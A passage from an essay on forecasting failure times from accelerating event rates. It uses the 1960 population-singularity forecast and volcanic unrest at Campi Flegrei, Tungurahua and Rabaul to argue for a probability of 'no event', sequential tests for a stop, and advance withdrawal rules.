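A forecaster who watched only the total would therefore have noticed the change about 20 years late. Any cumulative count of earthquakes also shows a change late, so a test for a change in trend should use the recent rate.

Inverse plots can also hide a departure from the fitted curve. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted the hyperbola to data from 1700 to 2000 and obtained a singularity in 2030. He wrote that the inverse population left the straight line after 2000, but with his parameters the unmodified hyperbola already gives about 8.5 billion people in 2000, a third too many. This gap is easy to miss on his inverse plot because it is less than 3% of the inverse population in 1700.

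Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a rounded peak:

N(t) = C / √[(t_s − t)² + w²]

Here t_s is the old singularity date and w, which he puts at 32 years, sets how early the curve bends away from the hyperbola. When the time left is much longer than w, the two curves are almost identical. They differ by 5% when the time left is three times w, and by 41% when it equals w. Early data are therefore little help in predicting whether a sequence will end in a singularity or a peak.

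Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, but the paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and its last section proposes holding the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. Shendruk reports that the birth rate today is about half what it was in 1960. Neither the forecast date nor its margin of error accounted for the chance that growth would not continue as before.

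Delay is another reason to distrust such a curve near its end. Li and colleagues prove that their models never reach a singularity if there is any fixed delay before an improvement speeds up later ones. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date. Children take roughly 20 years to become parents, so the population curve would probably have failed as the time left before its singularity approached a generation, even if families had stayed large.

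### Give "no event" a probability

The simplest correction is to add an outcome in which the sequence ends without the event. Let q be its probability, and let F(h) be the model's probability of failure by time h, given that failure happens eventually. The chance of the event by h is then

(1 − q) F(h)

If time s passes without the event, q rises to

q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − F(s))]

The next table takes the day-81 forecast from the eight-gap example with k unknown and adds a 40% chance of no failure. The last two rows apply if there has been no failure by day 100, before accounting for any new small events.

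| Forecast made on | Period ends | Failure certain eventually | 40% chance of no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 81 | Day 100 | 32% | 19% |
| Day 81 | Day 120 | 52% | 31% |
| Day 81 | Day 200 | 78% | 47% |
| Day 100 | Day 120 | 29% | 15% |
| Day 100 | Day 200 | 68% | 34% |

On day 81 the correction multiplies every probability by 0.6. By day 100 the factor has fallen to 0.5, because 19 days without a failure have raised the chance of no event from 40% to 50%.

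The small events since day 81 should also change q. Suppose they are five times as probable if the acceleration is continuing as if it has stopped. Multiplying (1 − q)(1 − F(s)) by five lowers the chance of no event to 16% and makes failure by day 200 57% likely. If the small events are instead five times as probable when the acceleration has stopped, the chance of no event rises to 83% and failure by day 200 falls to 11%. For simplicity, these figures keep the relative probabilities of different failure dates fixed. A full calculation would update them too.

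The starting value of q should come from every past acceleration that met the same entry rule, including those that stalled. If four out of ten stopped without an event, a flat prior gives q a mean of 42%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 69%. That estimate is imprecise, but leaving out the possibility of a stall sets q to zero, even though the records of Tungurahua and Campi Flegrei both include accelerations that stalled.

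### Look for a turn after every update

A forecaster can detect a stop by comparing a model in which the fitted acceleration continues with one in which the rate has levelled off or started to fall. For each new batch of data, the forecaster divides the second model's predicted probability by the first's and multiplies the result into a running product. If the acceleration is continuing as modelled, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the forecaster checks. The guarantee holds only if the forecaster fixes both models in advance, including how they average over unknown parameters and possible turning times.

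Even a good test takes time to detect that the acceleration has stopped. Suppose it stops when p = 1, k = 20 and t_f is ten hours away, so the rate is two events an hour. The table shows roughly how long the evidence takes, on average, to reach 20 to 1 if the forecaster knows every parameter and the time of the possible turn.

| What the rate does | Poisson events | Gamma events, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
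| Stays level | 6.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Falls in mirror image | 5.8 hours | 3.8 hours |

When events are random, more than half of the predicted remaining time passes before it is clear that the acceleration has stopped. It becomes clear sooner when events are regular, which is a practical benefit of using a gamma model when the data support one. Uncertainty about k, p and t_f delays detection, because a slower acceleration towards a later date can look like a level rate for a while.

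The recorded rate can also drop because the network is missing events, so the forecaster should check for missed events before concluding that activity has slowed.

### The failure time is not the event

Ignatieva and colleagues note that volcanologists commonly interpret t_f as the onset of the eruption process, which may not coincide with an explosion at the surface. The two can be far apart in time. *Probabilistic-Numerical assessment of pyroclastic current hazard at Campi Flegrei and Naples city* (2016) describes Rabaul, a caldera in Papua New Guinea, where unrest accelerated without an eruption and a later eruption came after only hours of acceleration.

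A forecast should therefore include a separate distribution for the gap between t_f and the event. Suppose the posterior for t_f has a standard deviation of 1.7 hours, and past explosions came on average one hour before t_f, with a standard deviation of one hour. If the two errors are independent, the forecast time of the explosion is one hour before the estimated t_f, with a standard deviation of √(1.7² + 1²), or 2.0 hours. Where there are no past events from which to estimate the gap, as at Campi Flegrei, the forecaster should publish t_f as a property of the ground movement and not call it an eruption date.

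### Decide in advance when to withdraw

Without a rule, a forecaster can keep moving the date later indefinitely. A forecast could state from the start that the forecaster will withdraw it if any of these things happens:

1. The running ratio reaches 20 to 1 in favour of a stop.
2. The 95th percentile of the first published forecast passes without the event. Any later date then counts as a new forecast, and the old one as a miss.
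3. The median date moves later as fast as time passes for a third of the original lead time.
4. The record becomes too incomplete to show whether the rate is still rising.

The right thresholds depend on how much harm a false alarm or a missed event would do, so forecasters should set them using simulations and past sequences. A simple rule for the 1960 forecast would have been to withdraw it once growth was below what the curve required for five years in a row. That would have ended the forecast in about 1980, more than 40 years before the predicted date.

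When the acceleration stops, the forecaster should withdraw the date and go back to the volcano's long-term eruption rate, raised to reflect the recent unrest. Withdrawing the date does not mean the danger has passed. Tungurahua's failed explosion in November 2015 came three months before some of the most violent activity of its 17-year eruption, with more than 130 explosions in the first week of March 2016.
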